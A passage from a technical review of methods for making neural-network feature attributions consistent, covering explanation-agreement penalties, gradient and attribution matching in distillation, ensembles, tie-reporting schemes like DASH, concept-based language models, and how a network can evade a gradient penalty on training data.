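At λ = 0.5, accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points on Electricity. It fell by 1.7 points on California Housing, which was half of the ordinary network's advantage over a linear model. At a tolerance of ε = 0.01 in the error rate, only the Bank Marketing network with λ = 0.5 would be in the same Rashomon set as its ordinary counterpart. The comparison is slightly uneven because the developers trained the networks in the last two columns for 50 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for 30.

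The mixture of correlations mattered most on California Housing. With μ = 0 and λ = 0.5, accuracy fell to 80.3%, below that of the linear model. Setting μ to 0 leaves only one correlation in the penalty. The best μ varied between datasets and agreement measures, so users have to tune μ as well as λ.

### The random-feature test

Two attribution methods could also agree because both had become uninformative. To check for this, the developers doubled the number of features by adding random ones, retrained the networks, and counted how often at least one random feature ranked in the top five. If the rankings were random, this would happen more than 98% of the time.

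For LIME on Electricity, the figure fell from 11.8% with ordinary training to 9.1% with λ = 0.5. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, it fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. The developers conclude that PEAR does not corrupt the explanations, and no method got worse on these two datasets. On California Housing, however, the figure rose for five of the six methods, including SHAP, where it went from 8.7% to 20.4%. Training with λ = 0.5 also reduced accuracy the most on California Housing.

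The test rules out attributions that are close to random. It can't show that the informative features are in the right order, because a method that gave every applicant the same ranking, with five real features at the top, would pass. It also can't detect shortcuts, since they are not random.

### Why the penalty favours linear functions

PEAR's experiments seem to have used integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the change in each feature. On Bank Marketing, random features reached the top five for 43.2% of inputs when the developers multiplied the gradient by the input, but for only 1.1% with the plain gradient and 0.0% with integrated gradients. If the developers did omit the multiplication from integrated gradients, PEAR compares the gradient at the input with the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. The two are identical for a linear function,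 because its gradient is the same everywhere.

For f = x₁² + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃, the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (2, 1.5, 0.5), which ranks x₁ first. The average gradient along the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) is (1, 1.5, 0.5), which ranks x₂ first. The Pearson correlation between the two gradients is 0.65, and the Spearman correlation is 0.5. Replacing x₁² with x₁ raises both correlations to 1 without changing the output at either endpoint. If the data don't determine the function's values between the endpoints, PEAR favours the linear version.

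The developers measured how close to linear the network was by choosing planes through three random data points, fitting a linear model to the network's scores on each plane, and averaging the size of the errors. On the Electricity dataset, the error fell as λ rose. It fell by a similar amount when they used more weight decay instead of PEAR, but this barely improved agreement.

Scale may explain the difference. Multiplying f by 0.1 cuts the error of the linear fit by a factor of ten but leaves the two correlations at 0.65 and 0.5. Weight decay can make scores look more linear just by shrinking them, whereas PEAR has to change the direction of the gradients. Agreement also doesn't require linearity. If a function passes a weighted sum of the features through an increasing curve, its gradients all point the same way, so the two attributions agree perfectly however strongly the curve bends.

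If PEAR included the multiplication by feature changes used in integrated gradients, even a linear function could score badly on agreement. For example, with weights (3, 2, 1) and feature changes of (0.5, 1, 2), the integrated gradients are (1.5, 2, 2), so the first feature has the largest gradient but the smallest integrated gradient.

### Making the network fit its explanation

A related approach, ExpO, penalises the error of an explanation directly instead of comparing two of them. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define fidelity as how accurately a linear explanation predicts the network's output near the input. For each training example, their penalty works as follows:

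1. Draw random points around the example and compute the network's output at each.
2. Fit a linear model to those outputs, much as LIME does.
3. Add the linear model's mean squared error to the loss.

The penalty applies only to the part of the function that a linear explanation misses, so it does not discourage steep slopes. In Plumb and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, the error of LIME's explanations always fell by at least about a quarter, and usually by more than half, while accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. They also found that standard penalties on the size of the weights did not make networks easier to explain, which fits PEAR's later result with weight decay. A second version of ExpO penalizes variation in the output around each example to improve stability, meaning that explanations change less between nearby inputs.

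The second explanation can also come from the same network and method applied to a transformed input. Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC) flips or crops an image and trains the network so that the Grad-CAM heatmap is flipped or cropped in the same way. For each image, the loss compares how similar its two heatmaps are to each other with how similar they are to the heatmaps of other images in the batch. This discourages the network from giving every image the same heatmap, which would satisfy a loss based only on the similarity within each pair. In a batch of 16, identical heatmaps would give a CGC loss of ln 16, or about 2.8 per image, while heatmaps that matched only their own partners would give 1.1 with the loss's one parameter at a common setting of 0.5.

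Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested CGC on brain scans with three types of tumour. With CGC, the heatmap's highest point fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2% with ordinary training, and accuracy was 94.9%, up from 93.6%. The attributions became more plausible, but three tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. CGC did better when pixels were restored to a blank image in order of their attribution scores (0.78 against 0.73), ordinary training did better when pixels were removed in that order, and both scored 0.57 when whole regions were removed.

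Other researchers had predicted the tumour type from parts of the images in this dataset that lie outside the tumour, so a heatmap centred on the tumour does not prove that the network relies on the tumour. Akter and colleagues used a single random seed and did not measure agreement between networks. They also acknowledge that they did not measure the consistency under transformations that CGC trains for.

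### Explainer agreement does not carry over to other networks

No published study appears to have tested whether PEAR makes networks trained from different seeds give more similar attributions. The PEAR paper reports accuracy averaged over several runs, but each of its agreement scores compares attribution methods on a single network.

PEAR and ExpO do not guarantee that equally accurate models will give consistent attributions. For example, linear models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on savings and credit history disagree completely about which feature matters, yet for each model the two attributions in PEAR's loss agree perfectly and ExpO's fidelity penalty is zero.

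PEAR could still help indirectly. In Thackshanaramana's experiments, linear models agreed with each other much more than neural networks did. If PEAR makes networks more nearly linear, they may also become more alike, at least where features aren't interchangeable.

The nearest recent experiment compared models' predictions rather than their explanations. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that ten models trained on the same data, with reasons supplied alongside the labels, made very similar predictions, and infers that they probably use the same reasons. That inference is weak, since equally accurate networks can predict the same labels from different features.

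### Copying a reference network's outputs

A team can directly make attributions more consistent across networks by choosing one trained network as a reference and training every later network to match its attributions. This technique grew out of *distillation*, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher).

Distillation alone limits how far a student's predictions can move from the reference model's. In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) study how to retrain a model while changing few of its predictions. They show that minimising the prediction loss under a limit on this change has essentially the same solution as training on a mixture of the true labels and the old model's probabilities. In the ideal case, the best new model predicts a weighted average of the true class probabilities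 and the old model's.

None of this determines the attributions. On the bank's records, a student with weights (0, 1) on the two identical features gives the same outputs as a reference with weights (1, 0), so distillation on those records doesn't penalize the difference in weights.

### Matching gradients

Adding the distance between the two networks' input gradients to the loss does separate them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, show that this is almost the same as ordinary distillation on noisy inputs. (The Jacobian is the matrix of input gradients for all of a network's outputs.) For a reference T and a student S with one output each, the argument has three steps:

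1. Add noise ξ with mean zero and variance σ² to each feature independently. For small noise, the difference between the outputs is about (T − S) + ξ · (∇T − ∇S).
2. Square the difference. The cross term averages to zero because the noise does.
3. The remaining average is (T − S)² + σ²‖∇T − ∇S‖².

The first term is the usual distillation loss, and the second penalises differences between the student's and teacher's gradients. In the bank example, the first term is zero and the second is 2σ², or 0.02 for σ = 0.1. The second term falls to zero only when the student has the teacher's weights, (1, 0). Srinivas and Fleuret say the formula is exact for piecewise linear networks, but this holds only if the noise never moves an input into a different linear piece.

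The extra information comes from the noise. Independently adding noise to savings and credit history creates applicants in whom the two differ, and the records contain no such applicants. The reference's output for them depends on its random seed, not on any evidence about repayment, but the student still copies it. This makes the student consistent with the reference but gives no reason to think that the reference is right.

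In 2018, Srinivas and Fleuret tested gradient matching on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a nine-layer reference network on all the data and four-layer students on part of the data. The table gives the students' test accuracy in percent. The students in both rows also learned from the true labels.

| Images per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
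| Matching outputs | 12.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| Matching outputs and gradients | 13.8 | 33.4 | 39.6 | 49.5 | 52.4 | 54.6 |

Gradient matching helped when data were scarce but reduced accuracy by two points on the full dataset. A small student may be unable to match both the outputs and the gradients of a larger network while also fitting all the labels. Srinivas and Fleuret didn't report whether the students' attributions ranked pixels similarly to the larger network's.

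Gradient matching can fail in deep networks. In one experiment, training a network to match the output gradients of a 34-layer reference model did not reduce the gradient loss at all. The researchers suspect that the second derivatives vanish as they pass through the layers. Matching the gradients of intermediate layers worked better near the input, where the loss fell by 26%, than in the deepest layers, where it fell by 1%. Including a gradient-matching term in the loss therefore does not guarantee that the gradients match, and anyone who uses one should report how much it fell.

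Later work used the same idea for other purposes. For example, *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) trains student models to produce gradients like those of a robust teacher, so that they inherit its robustness.

### Matching explanations in distillation

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, add a more general penalty to the distillation loss. The penalty is 1 − cos(E_T, E_S), where E_T and E_S are the teacher's and student's attributions for the class the teacher predicts. The method works with any differentiable attribution. The experiments used Grad-CAM for ordinary networks and built-in attributions for B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to explain.

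With 50 ImageNet photographs per class, training a student model to match the reference model's Grad-CAM heatmaps raised its accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%. The share of images on which the two models predicted the same class rose from 55.5% to 61.7%. With the full dataset, accuracy stayed at 71.8% and the share rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%. These shares compare predictions, so they don't show how similar the models' attributions were.

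One experiment used photographs with boxes around the objects. The reference network placed 75.7% of its attribution inside the boxes. A student trained to match only the reference's outputs placed 60.1% there, and a student trained to match its attributions as well placed 71.1%. The second student thus learned the reference's general tendency to place attribution on objects, but two networks could each place 71% inside the boxes while highlighting different parts of an object.

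Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested a version of the method that takes less compute. They computed the reference's attribution once per image, rather than at every step, and cropped or flipped it together with the image. With 50 photographs per class, a student trained this way was 38.7% accurate, compared with 45.4% when they recomputed the attributions each time and 37.3% with ordinary distillation.

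Recent work has applied attribution matching in new settings. *XD-RCDepth* (2025) uses a cosine loss between Grad-CAM maps to train a small network that estimates distances from radar and camera data. *Knowledge Distillation* (2025) feeds the teacher's integrated gradients to the student as augmented data instead of adding a loss. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) penalises the squared difference between a text model's integrated gradients and attributions from an outside source.

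None of these studies seems to have trained several students from one reference and compared them with each other. Similarity to the reference guarantees only limited similarity between students. If two students' attributions each have a positive cosine similarity c with the reference's, their cosine similarity to each other is at least 2c² − 1. This minimum is 0.81 for c = 0.95 but slightly below zero for c = 0.7, where the two students' attributions might not be similar at all.

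### Errors in the reference

A student that matches its reference perfectly also relies on the same shortcuts. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) trains students only to match a teacher's attributions, so a spurious feature that did not contribute to the teacher's output should not influence the student. By the same reasoning, the student will inherit any spurious feature that did contribute.

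Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the favourable case with photographs of land birds and water birds. In the training images, the background always indicated the type of bird. They used a reference model that earlier researchers had guided to rely on the bird rather than the background, then tested student models on images with the backgrounds swapped. The table gives accuracy and agreement with the reference model's predictions, in percent.

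| Student architecture | Accuracy, outputs only | Accuracy, outputs and Grad-CAM | Agreement, outputs only | Agreement, outputs and Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 32.2 | 55.5 | 64.4 |
| EfficientNet | 27.5 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| MobileNet | 22.3 | 36.0 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1 | 37.0 | 57.1 | 68.6 |

Matching attributions raised every student's accuracy by at least ten percentage points. But every student was still right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so most of their predictions still followed the background. The reference sometimes followed the background too. The first ConvNeXt student agreed with it on 55.5% of images but was right on only 20.5%, so both were wrong on at least 35%, and the reference was right on at most 65%.

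The students' extra errors are consistent with *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), which examined eight methods for removing a network's reliance on shortcuts and found that ordinary distillation often left students more reliant on shortcuts than their teachers. Debiasing transferred best when student and teacher were similar in size. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) addresses the related problem that a student trained to imitate a teacher's outputs also learns the teacher's systematic errors.

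High agreement can't reveal such errors. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of disease detection from poultry sounds, points out that a persistent background artefact can score highly across many models and so appear to be a robust feature. Agreement between students is even weaker evidence if they all copy one reference, because they did not arrive at their attributions independently.

The choice of reference is also arbitrary unless a team has a reason for it. Suppose one bank picks a reference with weights (1, 0) and another bank picks an equally accurate one with weights (0, 1). The networks within each bank will agree, but an applicant whom both banks refuse will get two different explanations, just as with two random seeds. A team could check several candidates for known shortcuts before choosing one, or use the average of several networks as the reference.

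## Alternatives to penalising explanations

Averaging several networks can replace an explanation penalty. Random differences between networks partly cancel in an average, so two averages, each over networks trained from a different set of random seeds, should differ less than two single networks do. A team could also report only the feature orderings that all good models share, or decide before training which concepts a network will use. An explanation penalty is worth using only if it does better than these methods.

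### Averaging the weights of one network

The cheapest kind of averaging happens within a single training run. Training changes the weights after every batch of examples, and late in training the weights tend to wander around a minimum instead of settling in it. *Stochastic weight averaging*, a method from 2018, averages the weights at several late points. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, proposed an "aggressive" version:

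1. After every batch, update a running average of the weights.
2. At the end of each pass through the data, replace the network's weights with this average.
3. Continue training from there.

A variant updates the average only after unusually large steps.

Averaging the weights of two separate networks can produce an inaccurate network, but weights from one run are usually close together, and Madhyastha and Jain assume that the loss is convex in the small region around them. However, averaging within a run does not make runs with different seeds reach the same minimum. It should therefore remove differences caused by movement around a minimum, but not those caused by runs reaching different minima.

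They tested the method on text classification, with ten networks per dataset that differed only in the seed. Most comparisons use attention, the weights with which these networks combine the words of a text. With ordinary training, 40 to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds on average. Weight averaging made the attention more similar, cutting the relative entropy between attention distributions by about 60% on one dataset. It also increased the overlap between the top fifth of words according to input gradients and LIME, though the paper shows these gains only in plots.

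The results for attention are the weakest evidence. Attention is part of the internal computation, so two networks could compute the same function with different attention. Relative entropy can also fall just because attention becomes more even. For a text of two words, attention of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) gives a relative entropy of 1.76, whereas (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) gives only 0.0008, even though the two networks rank the words in opposite orders in both cases. The overlap of the top words doesn't have this problem.

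Madhyastha and Jain also report a 72% improvement in stability, but this figure refers to the spread of accuracy between seeds, not to attributions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their convolutional networks' accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 89.8 ± 0.79 | 90.2 ± 0.25 |
| Diabetes (clinical notes) | 87.4 ± 2.26 | 85.9 ± 0.25 |
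| SST (film reviews) | 82.0 ± 1.01 | 82.5 ± 0.39 |
| Anemia (clinical notes) | 90.6 ± 0.98 | 91.9 ± 0.20 |
| AgNews (news) | 95.5 ± 0.23 | 96.0 ± 0.11 |
| ADR Tweets (drug side effects) | 84.6 ± 2.65 | 84.4 ± 0.54 |

Accuracy rose or barely changed on five datasets. On Diabetes it fell by 1.5 percentage points, which exceeds a tolerance of ε = 0.01. Because the method needs only one training run, it is a natural first comparison for any penalty.

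### Voting among networks

The selective ensembles that Black and colleagues proposed in 2021 combine separate networks instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train n networks that differ only in the seed, or in another arbitrary choice such as one missing training example.
2. For each input, count how many networks predict each label.
3. Test whether the lead of the most common label over the runner-up could be due to chance, as if each vote between the two were a coin toss.
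4. Return the winning label if the p-value is at most α, usually 0.05. Otherwise abstain, which means giving no prediction.

At α = 0.05, an ensemble of five networks abstains on every input, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With two classes, at least nine of ten networks must agree for the ensemble to make a prediction, or at least fifteen of twenty.

For any input, the ensemble has at most an α chance of returning a label that differs from the one most networks trained this way would predict. The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, so that label can still be wrong. If the ensembles abstain on at most a share β of inputs, two of them disagree on at most 2(α + β) of inputs on average, where an abstention by only one counts as a disagreement.

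In the experiments, selective ensembles of ten or more networks never predicted different labels for the same test input, but they abstained on some inputs. The table shows results for different seeds, in percent, with abstentions counted as errors in the last column.

| Dataset | Abstentions, 10 networks | Abstentions, 20 networks | Accuracy, ordinary vote of 20 | Accuracy, selective vote of 20 |
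|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 29.1 | 16.5 | 74.7 | 66.4 |
| Adult | 4.3 | 2.4 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Seizure | 2.6 | 1.4 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| Warfarin | 5.0 | 3.1 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 3.9 | 2.3 | 82.2 | 81.0 |

To compute attributions, Black and colleagues averaged the networks' input gradients for the label that won the vote. They report that ordinary ensembles doubled agreement on key measures on average, and that agreement rose with the number of networks. Abstaining increased agreement further where abstentions were common, as on German Credit. But this gain comes from leaving out the inputs on which the networks disagree about the label, so it does not make any applicant's attribution more consistent.

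Black and colleagues describe the increase as linear, but it must level off because a correlation can't exceed 1. A simple model gives an idea of the shape. If each network's gradient is a common part plus independent noise, and two single networks have a correlation of r, then two averages of n networks have a correlation of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The Pearson correlation between single networks on German Credit was 0.28. The formula predicts 0.66 for averages of five networks and 0.85 for averages of fifteen.

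An averaged gradient is also faithful to a model the bank can deploy, because it is the gradient of the networks' average output. Suppose half of the networks have weights (1, 0) on savings and credit history and the other half have (0, 1). Their average output has weights (0.5, 0.5), so it relies on both features. The squared penalty selected the same solution, but averaging doesn't require choosing λ. If the bank uses the vote instead of the average output, the averaged gradient is less faithful, because it describes a score that the vote doesn't use.

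The main disadvantage is that fifteen networks need fifteen times as much computation as one, both for training and for each prediction. An input-gradient penalty roughly doubles the computation for training and adds none for prediction. A fair comparison would measure how consistent each method's attributions are at the same accuracy and with the same computation.

Averaging over networks doesn't give two interchangeable features a consistent ranking. Suppose each of twenty networks is equally likely to have a weight of 1 on savings and 0 on the other feature, or the reverse. The average weight on savings is the share of networks that use savings, which typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.11. Two such ensembles have similar attributions, but they may rank the features differently by chance.

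### Why no ranking suits every network

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this problem into a theorem. They define three properties of a feature ranking:

- It is *faithful* to a network if it places one feature above another whenever the network's attribution scores do.
- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every network.
- It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features.

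The theorem rules out a ranking with all three properties if, for any two features in a correlated group, the first has a higher score in some networks and the second in others. The paper's scores measure a feature's importance over a whole dataset, but the argument applies equally to scores for one applicant.

Network A has weights (1, 0) on savings and credit history, and network B has weights (0, 1). A complete ranking must put one feature first, say savings. If the ranking is also stable, it must put savings first for both networks. But B gives credit history the higher score, so the ranking isn't faithful to B. Putting credit history first would likewise be unfaithful to A.

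Under the definitions as stated, this conclusion doesn't depend on completeness. A ranking faithful to A must put savings above credit history, and a ranking faithful to B must do the reverse, so no ranking can be faithful to both, even if it may leave other pairs unordered. Leaving these two features unordered avoids the conflict only if "faithful" means that the ranking never contradicts a network's scores. Caraker and colleagues seem to intend this weaker meaning, because they propose giving up completeness to solve the problem. They verified the theorem with Lean, a program that checks proofs, but such a check doesn't show that a theorem needs all of its conditions.

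Caraker and colleagues show that networks rank two features in opposite orders under a strong symmetry. Swapping the features must leave the data distribution unchanged, the model class must contain the swapped version of every model, and training must treat the two features alike. Every network then has a counterpart with the features swapped and the same loss, and each order is equally likely, provided the two features' scores are never exactly equal.

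Correlation alone doesn't make feature rankings unstable. In a set of tumour measurements, the ranking of two features with a correlation of 0.98 reversed in 48% of comparisons between boosted-tree models, but the ranking of another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, reversed in only 2%. On loan data from Lending Club, none of the correlated pairs had an unstable ranking, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. The abstract's claim that ranking collinear features "reduces to a coin flip" therefore holds only for features of nearly equal importance.

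It is unclear how close to equal the features' true effects have to be. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2, one of the paper's simulations gives a reversal rate of 48% and another gives zero.

Instability is still common. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features was ranked in the less common order in more than 10% of the models. They also trained 20 small neural networks on the tumour data, and 87% of all feature pairs were unstable by a similar criterion. When they ran SHAP repeatedly on one network, only 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks rather than noise in SHAP.

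### Averaging SHAP values and reporting ties

The proposed remedy, called DASH, averages attributions over many models and gives two features the same rank when their averages are too close to separate:

1. Train M models with different seeds.
2. For each model, compute every feature's average absolute SHAP value over a test set.
3. Average these scores over the models.
4. For each pair of features, divide the average difference in score by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, report a tie.

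Suppose M = 25, savings scores 0.02 higher than credit history on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 across models. The standard error is 0.10/√25 = 0.02, so the ratio is 1 and the features tie. With 100 models and the same average difference and standard deviation, the ratio would be 2, and savings would rank first. A tie means that M models were too few to detect a difference, not that the two features are equally important.

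The ties are essential because, when two features are exactly symmetric, averaging more models shrinks the difference between their scores but leaves each order equally likely. Averaging alone gives a stable order only when one feature scores higher on average. For example, perimeter and area, the tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, have average scores of 0.940 and 0.901. The table shows how often their order reversed between averages of M models.

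| Models averaged (M) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 44.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

The zero is probably an artefact, because the experiment used a pool of 50 models and, if it sampled them without replacement, every average of 50 used the same models. The paper's own formula implies an error rate of about 14% for this pair with 50 models, and about 120 models are needed to reach 5%. In a simulation with less extreme pairs, averaging 25 models cut reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. This is a large improvement, but the figure in the executive summary is less than 1%.

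In a simulated lending system, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 boosted-tree models on 10,000 applications with five correlated income features. The main reason for refusal varied between models for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants. They report that averaging across models made the main reason completely stable. But 25 models give only one average of 25, so a convincing test would compare it with the average of a second set.

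The most important difference between DASH and an ensemble is that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged. Suppose the bank uses network A, which relies only on savings. DASH reports a tie between savings and credit history, so the bank tells a refused applicant that both mattered. She then improves her credit history, but A's output stays the same. The tie correctly describes the set of equally accurate models but is misleading about the one that refused her. Caraker and colleagues accept that DASH explains what a class of models learns. For questions about one deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning that the values are unstable.

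### When a penalty breaks the tie

An explanation penalty can avoid the contradiction by changing which networks training produces. Caraker and colleagues list three cases in which the theorem does not apply: the features are uncorrelated, training always gives the same model, or training has a built-in preference for certain features. A rationale mask on credit history builds in such a preference. If the mask works, every network relies on savings, so the ranking "savings first" is stable, complete and faithful to all of them.

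However, masking savings instead would reverse that ranking, and the networks would fit the records equally well. A team can check whether the mask determines the ranking by training a second set of networks with the mask moved to the other feature. If accuracy stays the same and the ranking reverses, the order came from the mask rather than the data.

This is not necessarily a fault. The ranking reflects information that the records lack, such as what the loan officer knows about recent immigrants. But a rule that penalised whichever feature comes first in the alphabet would make the networks agree just as well. Their attributions would correctly show that they rely on savings, but the agreement would not be evidence that savings predicts repayment better than credit history does.

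A penalty that treats two features alike doesn't break a tie between them. The squared penalty favours equal weights, but real training stops slightly short of the minimum. Two networks might end up with gradients of (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501), which are practically identical but rank the features in opposite orders. A study that compares only rankings should therefore treat near-equal scores as ties, or it will count this as complete disagreement. PEAR, which rewards agreement between attribution methods on one network, also gives neither feature an advantage.

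### Reporting only the shared orderings

If faithfulness means never contradicting a network, the most informative ranking that is both faithful and stable places one feature above another exactly when all good models do. This ranking is a *partial order*, which leaves a pair of features unranked if the models disagree about it. In 2023, Laberge and colleagues studied this kind of consensus across Rashomon sets and concluded that feature rankings are inherently partial.

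The partial order is stricter than averaging. In the tumour data, the average score ranks perimeter above area, although almost half of the individual models rank them the other way round. The partial order leaves the two features unranked.

Whether two features can be ranked depends on the tolerance ε and on how strongly the features are correlated. Suppose a linear model with squared-error loss has two features of unit variance, and the best weights are 0.5 for savings and 0.3 for credit history. Moving both weights to 0.4 makes them equal with the smallest increase in loss, which is 0.02 × (1 − r) when the correlation is r. If the features are uncorrelated, the increase is 0.02, so savings ranks first in every model within ε = 0.01. If their correlation is 0.9, the increase is only 0.002, and some models within the same tolerance rank credit history first, so the partial order doesn't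 rank either feature above the other.

Partial orders can also omit claims that are true of every model. Suppose savings and credit history are identical in the records, their non-negative weights must add up to 1, and loan amount, which is unrelated to them, has a weight of 0.6. The model with weights (1, 0, 0.6) ranks savings first, loan amount second and credit history third. The model with weights (0, 1, 0.6) reverses that order. The models therefore disagree about every pair of features, but in every model savings and credit history together have a larger total weight than loan amount. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting totals for correlated groups for this reason.

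For neural networks, checking every good model is difficult. A sample of twenty networks can show that an ordering is not shared by all good networks, but it can't prove that one is. If 10% of good networks reverse an ordering, there is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of twenty independently sampled networks will reverse it. A narrow sample of the Rashomon set therefore makes too many orderings look shared. The search methods of Li and colleagues, which look for models with different feature importance, would help by finding exceptions that training with new seeds rarely produces.

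Compared with a penalty, a partial order needs no assumption about which feature a network ought to use, and it can describe an existing set of models. However, it may leave a bank without a main reason to give a refused applicant. The bank would then have to say that savings or credit history mattered, depending on the model.

### Fixing the concepts before training

The methods so far take the input features as given. Language models predict missing or upcoming pieces of text called tokens, and a single token is often too small a unit for a useful explanation. One alternative is to decide before training which human concepts the explanation will use, and to build them into the network.

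In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this with Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs with about eight billion weights. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts by collecting tags from millions of documents and merging those with the same meaning. They then trained a separate model to label text with these concepts and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens.

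The *concept module* sits between the main body of the network and the last layer, which scores every possible token. In outline, it writes the network's internal state h as a sum:

h = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + rest.

Here cₖ is how strongly concept k is active, and eₖ is the direction in the network's internal space that represents it. The rest holds information that the named concepts don't cover. The last layer is linear, so a token's score is also a sum, with one contribution from each concept and one from the rest. If two concepts contribute 1.2 and 0.5 and the rest contributes 0.3, the score is exactly 2.0. The concepts' contributions are their attributions, so computing them requires neither LIME's approximation nor SHAP's sampling. Concept bottleneck models, the older design behind this one, add a loss term that penalises concept activations for differing from their labels, but it doesn't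 penalise attributions.

The *masking objective* concerns attributions to input tokens. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask symbol and has the network predict the originals from the remaining tokens, so the network learns what to predict when a token is missing. An ordinary network isn't trained this way, so an attribution method that blanks out an input may be measuring the network's response to a kind of input that was absent from its training.

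Masking could also make attributions more consistent. Suppose savings and credit history are always equal in the bank's records, and training randomly hides one or both. For an applicant with a value of 1, where the average is 0, the best prediction is 1 if either feature is visible and 0 if both are hidden. Every network that learns these predictions gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5. Without masking, a network with weights (1, 0) gives savings the whole score. Masking only adds training examples with hidden features, so networks can still differ on an applicant with high savings and a poor credit history.

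### What can still vary between runs

Two training runs that use the same concept library share the concept names, the labels that define them and the additive form of the score. Their explanations therefore use the same vocabulary, whereas a method that looks for concepts in a trained network may find different ones each time.

The contributions can still differ between runs. If the concepts "mortgages" and "interest rates" are almost always active together, one run might give the first a contribution of 1 and the second 0, while another does the opposite, and both produce the same token scores. Savings and credit history were interchangeable in the same way. Merging tags with the same meaning removes duplicates, but not different concepts that tend to occur together. The way the network computes each activation from the text can also vary, and so can the content of the rest.

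Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computation and found that the module reduced performance only slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These results show that fixing concepts in advance needn't make a language model much weaker, but not that two runs would attribute the same prediction to the same concepts. Testing that would require training the model twice with the same concept library and comparing the concepts' contributions on the same text.

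### Information outside the named concepts

A common objection to concept models is that information can leak past the concepts. The simplest way is through the remainder, the part of a token's score that isn't assigned to any named concept. If most of the score comes from the remainder, the named concepts explain little of the prediction, even though the concept contributions and the remainder add up exactly to the score.

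Madsen and colleagues found that models with larger training budgets sent more of their prediction through the concepts and less through the residual part, separated known from unknown content more cleanly, and predicted the concept labels more accurately. For three of four such measures, trends in small models closely predicted the values for Steerling-8B. These results are evidence against the worry that bigger models increasingly bypass their concepts. But the trend doesn't show how much of the prediction still bypasses them at any given size, and even a small remainder could decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores.

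Information can also leak through the concepts themselves. For example, a model might set the activation of "finance" to 0.70 in texts about one country and 0.75 in texts about another, and use the difference to predict the next token. The whole contribution would be attributed to "finance", so a measure of how much of the prediction passes through concepts would not detect the leak. The measure would even improve if more information leaked this way. More accurate concept labels wouldn't rule out the leak either, because both activations correctly indicate that the text is about finance.

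## How a network can satisfy the constraint and still use the feature

A bank that masks credit history wants its network to stop relying on it, but an explanation penalty acts on attributions. In a nonlinear network, changing a feature can change the output even if the feature's penalty is zero on every training example. Researchers have also trained networks to produce chosen attributions while barely changing their predictions.

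### Flat at the data

Suppose credit history is a yes-or-no feature, x, which is 1 for applicants who have one and 0 for the rest, and a network computes

f = 3x² − 2x³.

The derivative, 6x(1 − x), is zero at x = 0 and x = 1. A penalty on the input gradient is therefore zero for every applicant, so raising λ has no effect. But f still rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The slope reaches 1.5 between these values, where there are no applicants.

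Integrated gradients show that the network relies on the feature. From a baseline of 0 to x = 1, the average slope is 1 and the feature changes by 1, so its score is 1. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes this as the usual justification for the method, since the path from the baseline crosses the region where the output changes even if the output is flat near the input.

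*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a simpler example. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 1 is zero. This violates the paper's sensitivity axiom, which requires a nonzero score for a feature if it is the only difference between the input and the baseline and the predictions differ. A gradient penalty would still detect this function at x = 0, where the slope is 1, but it would miss the cubic at both values.

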